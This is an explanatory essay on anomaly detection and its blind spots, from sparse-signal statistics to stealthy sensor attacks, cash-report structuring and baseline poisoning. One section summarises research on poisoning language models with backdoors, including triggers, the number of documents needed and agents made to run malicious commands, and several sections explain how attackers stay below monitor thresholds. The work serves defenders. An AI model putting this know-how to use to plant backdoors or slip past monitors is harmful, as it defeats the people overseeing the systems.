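Collecting data for longer helps only if the attack lasts. For a simplified case, the statistician Yuri Ingster worked out precisely whether a better statistic could catch a small attack in one day's data. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) developed his answer into a practical test. Its suggested uses include detecting covert radio signals that add a little power to a few frequencies, and biological attacks while only a few places report slightly more symptoms than usual.

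The model has n independent observations, scaled so that each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attack shifts a small fraction ε of them upwards by μ. Two parameters describe how rare and how strong the shifts are:

ε = n^(−β)

μ = √(2r ln n)

As β rises from ½ toward 1, the number of shifted observations falls from about √n to only a handful. The shifts grow with r, and at r = 1 each is about as large as the largest of n normal observations.

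The sum of all observations rises by nεμ, or n^(1−β) × μ, while its standard deviation is √n. When β is above ½, the ratio of the two shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the sum becomes useless. Other tests can still work if r is above the detection boundary:

- ρ(β) = β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

Above the boundary, the best test's false-alarm and miss rates both go to zero as n grows. Below it, the two rates add up to 1 in the limit for every test, so no test does better than raising alarms at random.

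The best test normally depends on ε and μ, which a defender does not know. Higher criticism does without them. The idea goes back to the statistician John Tukey, who told his students of a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests had come out significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed comparing the number of significant results with the number expected. Donoho and Jin make this comparison at many significance levels α and keep the largest:

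HC = max over α of √n × (share of observations significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

They prove that this test succeeds everywhere above the boundary.

If about 250 of a million observations are shifted, β is 0.6 and the boundary is r = 0.1, which corresponds to a shift of 1.66 standard deviations. A test based only on the largest observation needs a shift above 1.93. In theory, higher criticism succeeds between 1.66 and 1.93, where tests based on the sum or the largest observation both fail, and every test fails below 1.66.

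These limits apply as n grows indefinitely, and a million is too small to reach them. For example, at a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, the most useful comparison is the number of observations above 3.6. Normally there are about 159, and the attack adds about 9, which is only 0.7 times the standard deviation of that count. Donoho and Jin warn that a test close to the boundary can need enormous samples.

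The same three regions do appear at a million observations, but at larger shifts. The table gives the detection rates of three simple alarms, which use the sum, the largest observation, and the number of observations above 4. Each has a false-alarm rate between 0.10% and 0.14%. Higher criticism uses counts like the third, but at every level.

| Shift of the 250 observations | Sum | Largest observation | Number above 4 |
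|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 33% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |

At a shift of 3, the attack raises the sum by 750, which is less than the sum's standard deviation of 1,000. But the number of observations above 4 rises from about 32 to about 71, an increase that ordinary variation almost never produces.

At a shift of 1, no test can do well. If each observation has an independent probability ε of being shifted, every test with false-alarm rate α obeys the limit:

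detection rate ≤ α + √(α(1 − α)χ²), where χ² = (1 + ε²(e^(μ²) − 1))^n − 1

Here χ² is the variance of the likelihood ratio between data with and without the attack. For this example it is 0.113, so a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.135% can detect the attack at most 1.4% of the time.

All of these tests need an accurate baseline, especially for extreme values. If 100 in a million innocent observations exceeded 4, instead of the 32 that a normal distribution predicts, the alarm based on that count would go off nearly every time. The observations do not have to be normally distributed, but the defender has to know the distribution of the innocent ones. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived the boundary for a much wider class of distributions and showed that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference,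 Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes further extensions, including one in which the shifted observations also have a different spread.

In the attack on the 5,000-account service, 50 accounts each send one extra request. A count of x requests is x/2 times as likely from an account with one extra request as from an innocent one. The evidence from each account is therefore proportional to its count, so adding up the counts is close to the best possible use of one day's data. If each account independently has a 1% chance of being involved, the limit above means that any test with a false-alarm rate of 0.135% has at most a 2.1% chance of detecting the attack each day. A test on the total has a 0.62% chance. To do much better, the operator needs more days of data or more information about each request.

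### Harm that does not depend on the share

Dilution matters most when a fixed number of harmful events can do the damage, however many harmless ones surround them. Language models, for example, learn from vast amounts of text from the public web. An attacker can publish documents there that are meant to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers call this data poisoning, and earlier work usually measured it by the poisoned share of the training data.

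Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share of poisoned documents is the right measure. The study was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They trained each combination of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each, for a total of 72 models.

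The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers counted the attack as a success if perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A hypothetical alarm that measured the poisoned share and went off at 0.001% would catch the attack on the smallest model but miss it on the largest. The largest model's training data could include about 1,550 poisoned documents without setting off the alarm, six times as many as the attack needed.

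A check on the model's average performance would miss the backdoor too. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned model with a clean one on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. The benchmark questions do not contain the trigger, so they do not activate the backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, that is, trained them further on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch from English to German after a trigger in more than 80% of cases once the data included 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

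The backdoors made models produce gibberish or change language, which are simple behaviours that do little harm, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, and in one test 50 to 100 examples that taught the opposite behaviour were enough to weaken the GPT-3.5 backdoor significantly. The study did not test whether a backdoor survives the full safety training that commercial models go through.

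Later work supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make a 4-billion-parameter model secretly misuse software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more.

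The result may also depend on model size when the behaviour is harder to learn. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make AI agents run a malicious command, then trained each model further on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens in the pretraining data, more than 200 times as many tokens as in the 250 documents. In the most successful set-up, at least one of 32 attempts ran the command on 13% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. All the models read the same amount of text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data. It does repeat the finding about benchmarks, as the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean one.

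Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples intended to make it answer in German when a certain name appeared. On their own, these examples had no effect, so an auditor who tested them alone would have found them harmless. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, although the poisoned share had fallen to under 5%. They attribute this to the clean examples, which lack the name and so let the model learn that the behaviour belongs with the name rather than with the task in general. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

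The share of training data that is poisoned does matter for damage that affects everything a model writes. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's loss on ordinary text follows an approximate power law in the poisoned share. An alarm on average prediction error could detect this damage, because the error rises as the harm grows.

Getting 250 documents into the training data is also harder than writing them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to tamper with between 100,000 and a million web pages for 250 documents to survive collection and filtering. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model.

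## Attacks unlike those the monitor was built for

Novel attacks can get past anomaly detection, even though the usual argument for using it is that it catches them. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the standard version of that argument: systems that match known attack patterns fail completely against new variants, while systems that model normal behaviour and flag departures from it can detect previously unseen attacks but raise more false alarms.

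However, an anomaly detector catches only what is unusual in the measurements chosen for it, and a new attack may look normal in those. The table lists four attacks on the 5,000-account service, assuming its only alarm is set on the daily total of suspicious requests.

| | Moves the daily total | Leaves the daily total alone |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack | A password-guessing script sends 5,000 suspicious requests | A thief takes over 100 accounts and sends as many suspicious requests as their owners would have |
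| Novel attack | A new worm spreads by sending thousands of malformed requests, which the software already counts as suspicious | Someone discovers that a request the software counts as innocent returns other customers' records, and sends it 200 times |

The alarm catches the password-guessing script and the worm and misses the other two. Novelty matters because the operator can replay a known attack and fix the monitor if no alarm goes off, but cannot do this for an attack nobody has thought of.

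In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) argue that many new attacks look statistically normal. They reviewed 937 records of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers exploited before the maker knew of them, and studied 42 incidents in more detail. Attackers mostly used the new flaws in familiar ways. For example, Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software, let attackers run their own code on a server, which attackers have long tried to do.

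The review relied on incident and vulnerability records rather than recorded traffic, so it cannot show how often such attacks would have changed a given statistic. Its finding also partly favours the monitors, because an alarm built for scanning will still go off if an attacker gets in through a new flaw and then scans thousands of machines. Jibunoh and colleagues point out that no machine-learning detector reported Log4Shell in the eight years before its disclosure. This is weak evidence against the detectors, because a flaw that nobody exploits produces no attack to detect.

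### How past attacks get into the design

Past attacks influence what a monitor measures, its fitted model, its time window and its threshold. For instance, the service counts "suspicious" requests because someone decided from experience which requests attackers tend to send.

Some detectors fit one model to normal activity and another to known attacks, and then check which fits the new data better. If p_B(x) is the probability density of a measurement x in normal activity and p_A(x) its density in known attacks, the score is the log-likelihood ratio:

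score = log p_A(x) − log p_B(x)

Suppose x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and averages 0 in normal activity and 4 in known attacks. The score simplifies to 4x − 8, which is −8 for a typical normal value and +8 for a typical known attack. A new attack that pushes x down to −4 is as far from normal as a typical known attack, but it scores −24, lower than almost all normal activity. A detector that measured only distance from normal would catch it, but would also raise an alarm for every harmless event equally far from normal.

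The best threshold can also depend on the attacks in the test data. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) describes a detector whose developers found that a threshold of 8.5 caught 99% of attacks in one data set, with a 4% false-alarm rate. In a second data set, the best threshold was 7.0, which caught 99.9% of attacks but had a 14% false-alarm rate.

### Why the window had to be six

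The effect of the time window is easiest to see in a detector called stide, because its blind spot is exact. Researchers at the University of New Mexico developed stide to notice when someone had subverted a privileged program on a Unix computer. It uses system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to another machine. It works as follows:

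1. While the program runs normally, stide slides a window of fixed length along the record of its calls and stores every sequence that appears in the window.
2. It then slides the same window along new activity. A sequence that is already in the store scores 0, and any other sequence scores 1.
3. It adds up the mismatches over a stretch of activity, such as the last 20 windows. This total is the aggregate statistic.

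The New Mexico researchers found by trial that the window had to cover at least six calls to detect every attack in their data. Tan and Maxion worked out the reason in *Why 6?* (2002).

Suppose a program sometimes opens a file, reads it and closes it, and at other times reads a file, closes it and sends data over the network. It never does "open, read, close, send" in a row. If an attacker makes it do so, a monitor that checks three calls at a time will check "open, read, close" and then "read, close, send". Both are in its store of normal sequences, so it finds no mismatch, provided the calls before and after also form familiar sequences. Checking four calls at a time would reveal the attack.

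Tan and Maxion define a minimal foreign sequence as one that never occurs in the training data, although every shorter piece of it does. Stide can detect one only if its window is at least as long as the sequence. With a shorter window, it finds no mismatches, so lowering the mismatch threshold doesn't help.

They confirmed this with artificial data, using a training record of a million events. They inserted foreign sequences of two to nine events into test records and tried windows of two to fifteen events. Out of 112 combinations of sequence length and window length, stide missed the 28 in which the window was shorter than the sequence. A second detector, which estimates how probable each event is given the events before it, caught all 112. The inserted sequences were made of pieces that were rare in the training data, which favours a detector that uses probabilities.

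They then examined 11 attack recordings from the New Mexico data. Ten contained foreign sequences only two calls long. The eleventh, of an attack called decode, contained a single minimal foreign sequence of six calls: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. The well-known window length of six came from this one recording. Another research team had found, to its surprise, that a window of two worked as well as six on its own data.

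An operator therefore cannot work out the right window length from normal activity alone. A window long enough to catch every past attack will still miss a new one whose shortest foreign sequence is longer than the window. A longer window also makes it more likely that a harmless sequence is missing from the store and causes a false alarm, so Tan and Maxion seem too optimistic when they say that an overlong window only uses more computing power. They do mention that decode may have produced a false alarm of this kind, because nobody had established that the six-call sequence came from the attack rather than from normal behaviour that the training data lacked.

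### The closed-world criticism

Gates and Taylor trace the wider problem to Dorothy Denning's founding 1987 paper on anomaly detection, which assumed that anyone exploiting a system's weaknesses would have to use the system abnormally. Denning was writing about single computers. Gates and Taylor list nine assumptions later researchers made when they applied her idea to networks, and argue that most do not hold there.

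One assumption behind anomaly detection is that attacks are rare. On one day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines scanned at least 25,000 addresses each. They made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. If an operator fits a baseline to such traffic without removing the scans, the detector will treat scanning as normal. Another assumption is that anomalies are malicious. A 2005 study found eight classes of anomaly in network traffic, and only four could be attacks. The others included equipment outages and sudden crowds of legitimate visitors.

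Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a related criticism in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples. A spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate mail, but a detector meant to find new attacks has only examples of normal traffic, so it has to treat everything else as an attack. This works in a closed world, where the examples cover everything normal, but real network traffic is too varied for that. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* repeats the criticism and adds that models trained on benchmark data rarely cope with how varied real traffic is.

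Defenders of anomaly detection answer that the alternative is worse, because nobody can write a pattern for an attack before it exists. Gates and Taylor accept this point. Denning also thought operators could control false alarms by choosing the right statistical model and activities to profile. Tan and Maxion's experiment showed that a blind spot in one detector may not exist in another.

Gates and Taylor suggest first deciding which malicious activities matter, then looking for the anomalies those activities would cause. That should reduce false alarms, but it gives up part of the original promise of anomaly detection, because the operator is again designing the monitor around attacks someone has already thought of.

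### Leaving an attack type out of the training data

Researchers can test part of the disagreement by removing one type of attack from the training data, retraining the detector, and checking whether it still catches that type. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) did this with public benchmark recordings of network traffic.

Four of the detectors learned from labelled examples of normal traffic and attacks. Two of these, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, and the other two are neural networks. Two more detectors, an isolation forest and an autoencoder, learned from normal traffic alone. Each used 82 measurements from a single flow record, and Zaro set each detector's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of normal flows.

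The four detectors trained on labelled examples caught at least 99.9% of attack flows when the training data included every attack type. The table covers the four attack types with the most data and shows the share of each type's flows that these detectors caught when that type was left out of training. The isolation forest was not trained on any attacks.

| Type left out | Random forest | XGBoost | First neural network | Second neural network | Isolation forest |
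|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood from one or a few machines (DoS) | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Flood from many machines (DDoS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Average of all six types | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% |

The detectors trained on labelled examples all caught DDoS, plausibly because it resembles DoS, which was still in their training data. The isolation forest missed it entirely. A DDoS flood is unusual mainly in how many connections it makes, and a detector that examines one flow at a time does not count them. A simple alarm on the total number of connections might well have done better.

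The autoencoder averaged only 4.6%, even less than the isolation forest, so these results do not support learning from normal traffic alone as the way to catch new attacks. But the isolation forest was the best of the six on port scans, so it could still be useful alongside the others.

Detection rates also vary by chance between training runs. Zaro trained each detector five times, with different random samples of the data. The random forest caught between 81% and 85% of the unseen port scans in two of these runs and between 23% and 26% in the other three. Results also depend on the computer network being monitored. In a second benchmark, XGBoost caught all of the unseen password guessing, compared with 4% in the first. Average detection rates in the second benchmark were 83% for the random forest, 71% for XGBoost and 29% for the one neural network that Zaro tested on it.

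Because real examples of new attacks are scarce, some researchers instead test detectors on altered copies of known attacks. Zaro had planned to do the same and had included the left-out types only to check that the altered copies were realistic. The copies were not realistic, and the four detectors caught 91% to 99.7% of them, which overstated the detectors' performance on unseen types by 24 to 72 percentage points.

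Fitting the model without one attack type may still be too easy a test, because whoever chose the 82 measurements presumably knew about port scans and floods and could have chosen measurements that reveal them. The recordings also come from benchmarks rather than a working organisation's network, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

### Many clients mapping one service

Tavakkoli and colleagues ran a similar test in *SwarmReconGuard* on attacks that are visible only in the combined activity of many clients. Each client makes a few valid requests, but together they map out what the service holds. The detectors received the requests and responses but no communication between the attackers.

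The researchers built a synthetic city-government service and wrote scripts for 11 kinds of behaviour. Four were innocent, including bulk jobs and broad browsing that could easily look like an attack. Two were attacks that the researchers also used to fit the detectors. The other five were attacks that the detectors had never trained on:

- Coordinated clients avoid the service's diagnostic pages.
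- Each client's requests roughly match those of an innocent client.
- The clients mix their exploration with requests for popular pages.
- The clients add delays between requests.
- Attackers make up only 20% of an otherwise innocent crowd.

They ran each behaviour with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 client identities, ten times at each size, for a total of 440 runs. Each identity made three requests, which gave 3,666,300 requests across all runs.

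They recorded 299 separate streams of innocent requests, took each detector's highest score in each stream, and set its threshold at the third-highest of those 299 values. If a new innocent stream behaves like the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to have any of the 300 possible ranks, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top three. The intended false-alarm rate is therefore 1% per stream.

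The table shows four of the detectors. The heuristic is a weighted sum of six measurements, such as how many new pages the clients request and how evenly they cover the catalogue. The Gaussian detector computes the likelihood ratio between known attacks and innocent activity. The CUSUM detector adds up a version of this ratio over time, and the hybrid CUSUM adds up a mixture of several scores.

| Detector | Known attacks detected | Unseen attacks detected | False alarms on innocent runs |
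|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood ratio | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Heuristic | 93.75% | 7.5% | 0.625% |
| CUSUM | 75% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| Hybrid CUSUM | 48.75% | 21.5% | 0.625% |

The Gaussian detector caught all 80 runs of the known attacks but only 6 of the 200 runs of the unseen ones. Anyone who tested the four detectors only on known attacks would have picked it, although it was the worst of them on unseen attacks. The false-alarm rates are less precise than they look because there were only 160 innocent runs, so a single false alarm amounts to 0.625%.

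Adding up evidence helped most when there was a lot of it. The hybrid CUSUM caught no attacks that used 10 or 100 identities, but it caught 60 of the 70 that used 10,000. At most 20 of those 60 were known attacks, so it caught at least 40 of the 50 unseen ones at that size. A swarm of 10 makes only 30 requests in total, which provides little evidence to add up.

The gap between known and unseen attacks agrees with Zaro's results, but its size may be specific to this experiment. The researchers tested one synthetic service, all its clients were scripted, and it was overloaded at 1,000 identities and above. The detectors were trained on only two kinds of attack, and more variety might have helped. They were also given the start and end of each run, which a monitor on a live service would not have.

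### Good ranking, poor detection

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Gaussian detector had an AUROC of 0.748 on the unseen attacks but caught only 3% of them.

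Both figures can be right because AUROC compares attacks with all innocent cases, while an alarm threshold depends on the few innocent cases with the highest scores. An attack that scores higher than 950 of 1,000 ordinary days has an AUROC of 0.95. But if the operator can accept false alarms on only 10 of those days, the threshold has to be above the scores of the other 990, and the attack doesn't trigger the alarm.

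If the scores of innocent and attack runs were both normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.748 would mean attacks score 0.94 standard deviations higher on average. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would be 2.33 standard deviations above the innocent average, so about 8% of attacks would cross it.

Detection can be worse than this with real scores. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on the port scans that Zaro left out of its training data. At a 1% false-alarm rate it caught 10% of them, whereas it would have caught about half if the scores had been normally distributed. Zaro explains that the scans scored higher than most innocent traffic, but not higher than its long tail of odd, harmless flows.

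Ranking detectors by AUROC can put them in the wrong order. CUSUM had the lowest AUROC of the four detectors in the table on the unseen attacks, at 0.703, but it caught almost seven times as many of them as the Gaussian detector did.

### Exposure before detection

The detection rate also leaves out how much the attackers learn before the alarm goes off. Tavakkoli and colleagues measure this as exposure before detection, the share of the service's catalogue that the requests have revealed by then.

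Averaging exposure over detected attacks alone would be misleading. Suppose a detector catches one attack in ten, after 1% of the catalogue is exposed, and misses the other nine, which each expose 20%. The average is 1% over detected attacks but 18.1% over all ten. The average therefore includes missed attacks, using their exposure at the end of the run.

By this measure, the average exposure was 4.89% for CUSUM and 6.15% for both the Gaussian detector and the heuristic. The averages are low partly because they include the swarms of 10, which could not expose much with 30 requests. The measure also gives every item in the catalogue the same weight, although on a real service one leaked record may matter more than a thousand others. The detectors only monitored requests, so on a live service an early alarm would reduce harm only if someone acted on it before the swarm finished.

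## What a fixed threshold allows an attacker who knows it

In the examples so far, the size of an attack did not depend on the threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can choose the most harmful attack that stays below it, and can adjust the attack if the operator changes the threshold.

### The $10,000 cash report

A well-known threshold is the US requirement that financial institutions other than casinos report each cash transaction of more than $10,000 (eCFR, *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*). A related rule requires a bank to add together cash transactions on one business day if it knows they are by or for the same person, so splitting a large deposit within the day does not avoid the report.

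Someone with $90,000 from drug sales could deposit $9,000 on each of ten days, and no day's total would be large enough to require a report. Congress has therefore made it a crime to split up transactions to avoid the report, which is called structuring. The U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum prison sentence of five years, or ten if the offender is also breaking another US law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

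The offence depends on the depositor's purpose, which cannot be determined from the amounts alone. A restaurant that takes about $9,000 in cash a day might make the same ten deposits. Banks therefore also file suspicious-activity reports, which require judgement. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, and four other regulators, clarifies when banks must file them. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank has to file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect unlawful activity, and that transactions at or near $10,000 are not enough on their own.

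These amounts may soon rise. In January, a House committee voted 30 to 24 to advance a bill that would raise the threshold for cash reports to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills*, 2026). The bill would also raise some thresholds for suspicious-activity reports, including one from $5,000 to $10,000. FinCEN's director said in July that the Treasury might raise the thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, the Treasury Secretary told a House panel that the administration was moving toward relaxing the requirements (Hill, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*, 2026). A higher threshold would mean fewer reports about innocent customers, but someone could then bank the $90,000 without a cash report by depositing $30,000 on each of three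 days.

Near the Mexican border, the Treasury has lowered the threshold instead. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses, such as currency exchanges, in 30 ZIP codes to report cash transactions above $200. A replacement order that September raised the threshold to $1,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025). The latest version covers transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico until March 2027, while the standard $10,000 threshold still applies elsewhere. FinCEN evidently expects some people to stay below the new threshold too. It encourages businesses to report transactions that look as if someone has split them to stay under $1,000, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026).

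### Measuring the damage that fits under the line

People usually test a monitor by running it on a collection of attacks and counting how many it catches. Cárdenas and Daescu, in *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS*, object that this treats attacks like random equipment faults, even though a skilled attacker, unlike a broken sensor, tries to stay below the threshold. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) They propose comparing monitors by the damage the worst undetected attack could do at a given false-alarm rate.

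One study compared five detectors of electricity theft by how many watt-hours a thief could steal without setting off the alarm. The same approach helped to choose the threshold for a simulated chemical reactor. With a threshold below 1.8, no undetected attack could raise the pressure to 3,000 kilopascals.

A simple example shows how much monitors can differ by this measure. Suppose a monitor watches the residual of a flow meter that helps control the level of a water tank. In normal operation the residual is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker controls the residual for 100 steps, and the error in the water level is the sum of the residuals.

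Over 100 steps, a test without memory that raises an alarm above 3 allows a residual of 3 at every step, for a total of 300. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 8 subtracts 0.25 from its running sum at each step, or at most 25 over the same 100 steps. If the sum starts at zero and never exceeds 8, the residuals can add up to at most 8 + 25 = 33.

The comparison is fair because the two tests raise false alarms at about the same rate, every 741 steps on average for the test without memory and, by Siegmund's approximation, every 738 steps for CUSUM. The table shows the largest undetected error for attacks of different lengths.

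| Steps | Test without memory, line at 3 | CUSUM, allowance 0.25, line at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.75 |
| 10 | 30 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 300 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 258 |

CUSUM allows more damage from an attack of one or two steps, so an operator worried about sudden jolts as well as slow drift should run both tests, which at most doubles the false alarms.

The gap also depends on how the tank behaves. If it loses a tenth of any excess water at each step, the error stays at or below 30 with the memoryless test and 10.5 with CUSUM, however long the attack lasts.

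Sometimes a test has no acceptable threshold. If the tank can tolerate an error of only 60 after 100 steps, the threshold for the test without memory must be 0.6, and noise alone would exceed that on 27% of steps.

### How much the attacker has to control

The figures of 300 and 33 assume that the attacker can set the residual exactly, which requires cancelling the noise. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017) make the same assumption in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*. Their attacker knows the system, its prediction model and its detector perfectly, and can read and change every sensor at every step. The paper compares planning for this attacker to designing a building for a 1,000-year earthquake, since a system that is safe against such an attacker is also safe against weaker ones.

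A weaker attacker who can only add a constant to each reading, so that the noise remains, can do much less damage. Adding 0.54 per step gives the test without memory an even chance of raising an alarm within 100 steps, and the error after 100 steps is 54 instead of 300. CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 26 steps on average, when the error was about 14.

Hashemi and colleagues studied the chi-squared detector, which combines the residuals of all sensors into one number, z. This is the sum of their squares, scaled to allow for normal noise. They compared two strategies:

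- In a zero-alarm attack, z never crosses the threshold. An operator might notice the silence. The false-alarm rate in their simulation was 5% per step, so 100 steps without an alarm would normally happen only 0.6% of the time.
- In a hidden attack, z crosses the threshold exactly as often as it would without an attack, so the alarm rate looks normal.

A hidden attack can do unlimited damage because the detector registers only whether z crosses the threshold, not by how much. In the simulation, however, hidden attacks did noticeably more damage than zero-alarm attacks only when z reached at least ten times the threshold during alarms. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that a detector with a single threshold cannot limit such an attacker, and that operators need a combination of detectors or a modified detector.

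A second, much higher threshold that triggers immediate action would limit the size of a hidden attack. Suppose a test on one sensor has a first threshold of 1.64, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, and a second threshold of 6, which noise alone would cross about once in a billion steps. Over 100 steps, a hidden attack could keep 95 residuals at 1.64 and 5 at 6, for a total of about 186. Without the second threshold, the total would have no limit.

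Another option is to smooth the residual before testing it. *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues, 2019) uses a filter that removes rapid changes, which are mostly noise. The filter multiplies the noise variance by τω/(2√2), where τ is the time between samples and ω is the filter's cut-off frequency. If τω is 0.1, a standard deviation of 1 falls to 0.19, so a three-sigma threshold can come down from 3 to 0.56. But the filter also hides attacks that change rapidly. Their effect on a water level would mostly cancel out, but they could damage equipment that is sensitive to vibration.

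### Gradually shifting the baseline

Many monitors update their baseline as new data arrive, because normal activity changes. An attacker can exploit this by sending activity that shifts the baseline, which is called baseline poisoning. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that averages past data points and raises an alarm when a new point is more than a set distance from the average. If the attacker keeps adding points just within that distance, the average moves towards them, and eventually an attack that would have set off the alarm no longer does.

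How fast this works depends on how much past data the detector uses. If it averages all past data, each new point matters less than the one before, and the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov, who credit this result to Nelson and Joseph, show that the number grows in proportion to the distance if the detector uses only a fixed number of points.

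Suppose the 5,000-account service sets its threshold 300 above a running average that starts with 30 days of data, and an attacker can bring each day's total up to the threshold. The table shows how long the attacker would take to raise the average by different amounts.

| Rise in the average | All days count equally | Each new day has a weight of 1/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 52 days | 30 days |
| 900 | 582 days | 90 days |
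| 3,000 | More than 1,800 years | 300 days |

After 300 days with the shorter memory, the threshold has risen to 13,300, and the attacker can send about 3,300 extra requests a day without triggering an alarm.

But a threshold based on a long history adapts slowly to legitimate changes. Suppose the service has 1,000 days of data when new customers raise its true average from 10,000 to 11,000. If all days count equally, the threshold stays below the new average for more than six years, and during that time more than half of all days produce false alarms. If each new day instead gets a weight of 1/30, the threshold reaches the new average in 36 days.

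Kloft and Laskov found that a detector with a short memory can still be safe if the attacker faces other limits. They considered limits on the attacker's share of the data and on the false alarms that the shifted baseline causes, since an operator would notice too many false alarms. Such limits cap how far the attacker can move the average. Their experiments with real web traffic and attacks supported the theory.

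How far an attacker can move the average depends on the attacker's share of the points. If a fraction ν of the points come from the attacker, each a distance r ahead of the current average, and the rest stay centred on the original average, the average stops moving once it has shifted by rν/(1 − ν). An attacker who supplies 10% of the points can move it by only 0.11r, as long as the detector keeps learning from the innocent points.

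This protection does not carry over to a daily total. On the first day, the attacker's 300 extra requests are 3% of all requests, but they raise the total, which is that day's only data point. If the attacker does this every day, no unaffected data points remain to pull the average back.

Attackers can also poison detectors that use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. These detectors treat variation in those directions as normal and raise an alarm when the remaining variation is too large. Suppose the traffic on two network links usually rises and falls together, so that their sum divided by √2 has a standard deviation of 10 and their difference divided by √2 has a standard deviation of 1. A PCA detector with a three-sigma threshold learns this pattern and catches surges above about 4.2 on one link. If an attacker adds random traffic with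 a standard deviation of 10 to that link while the detector is learning, the detector treats more independent movement as normal and misses surges of up to about 43.

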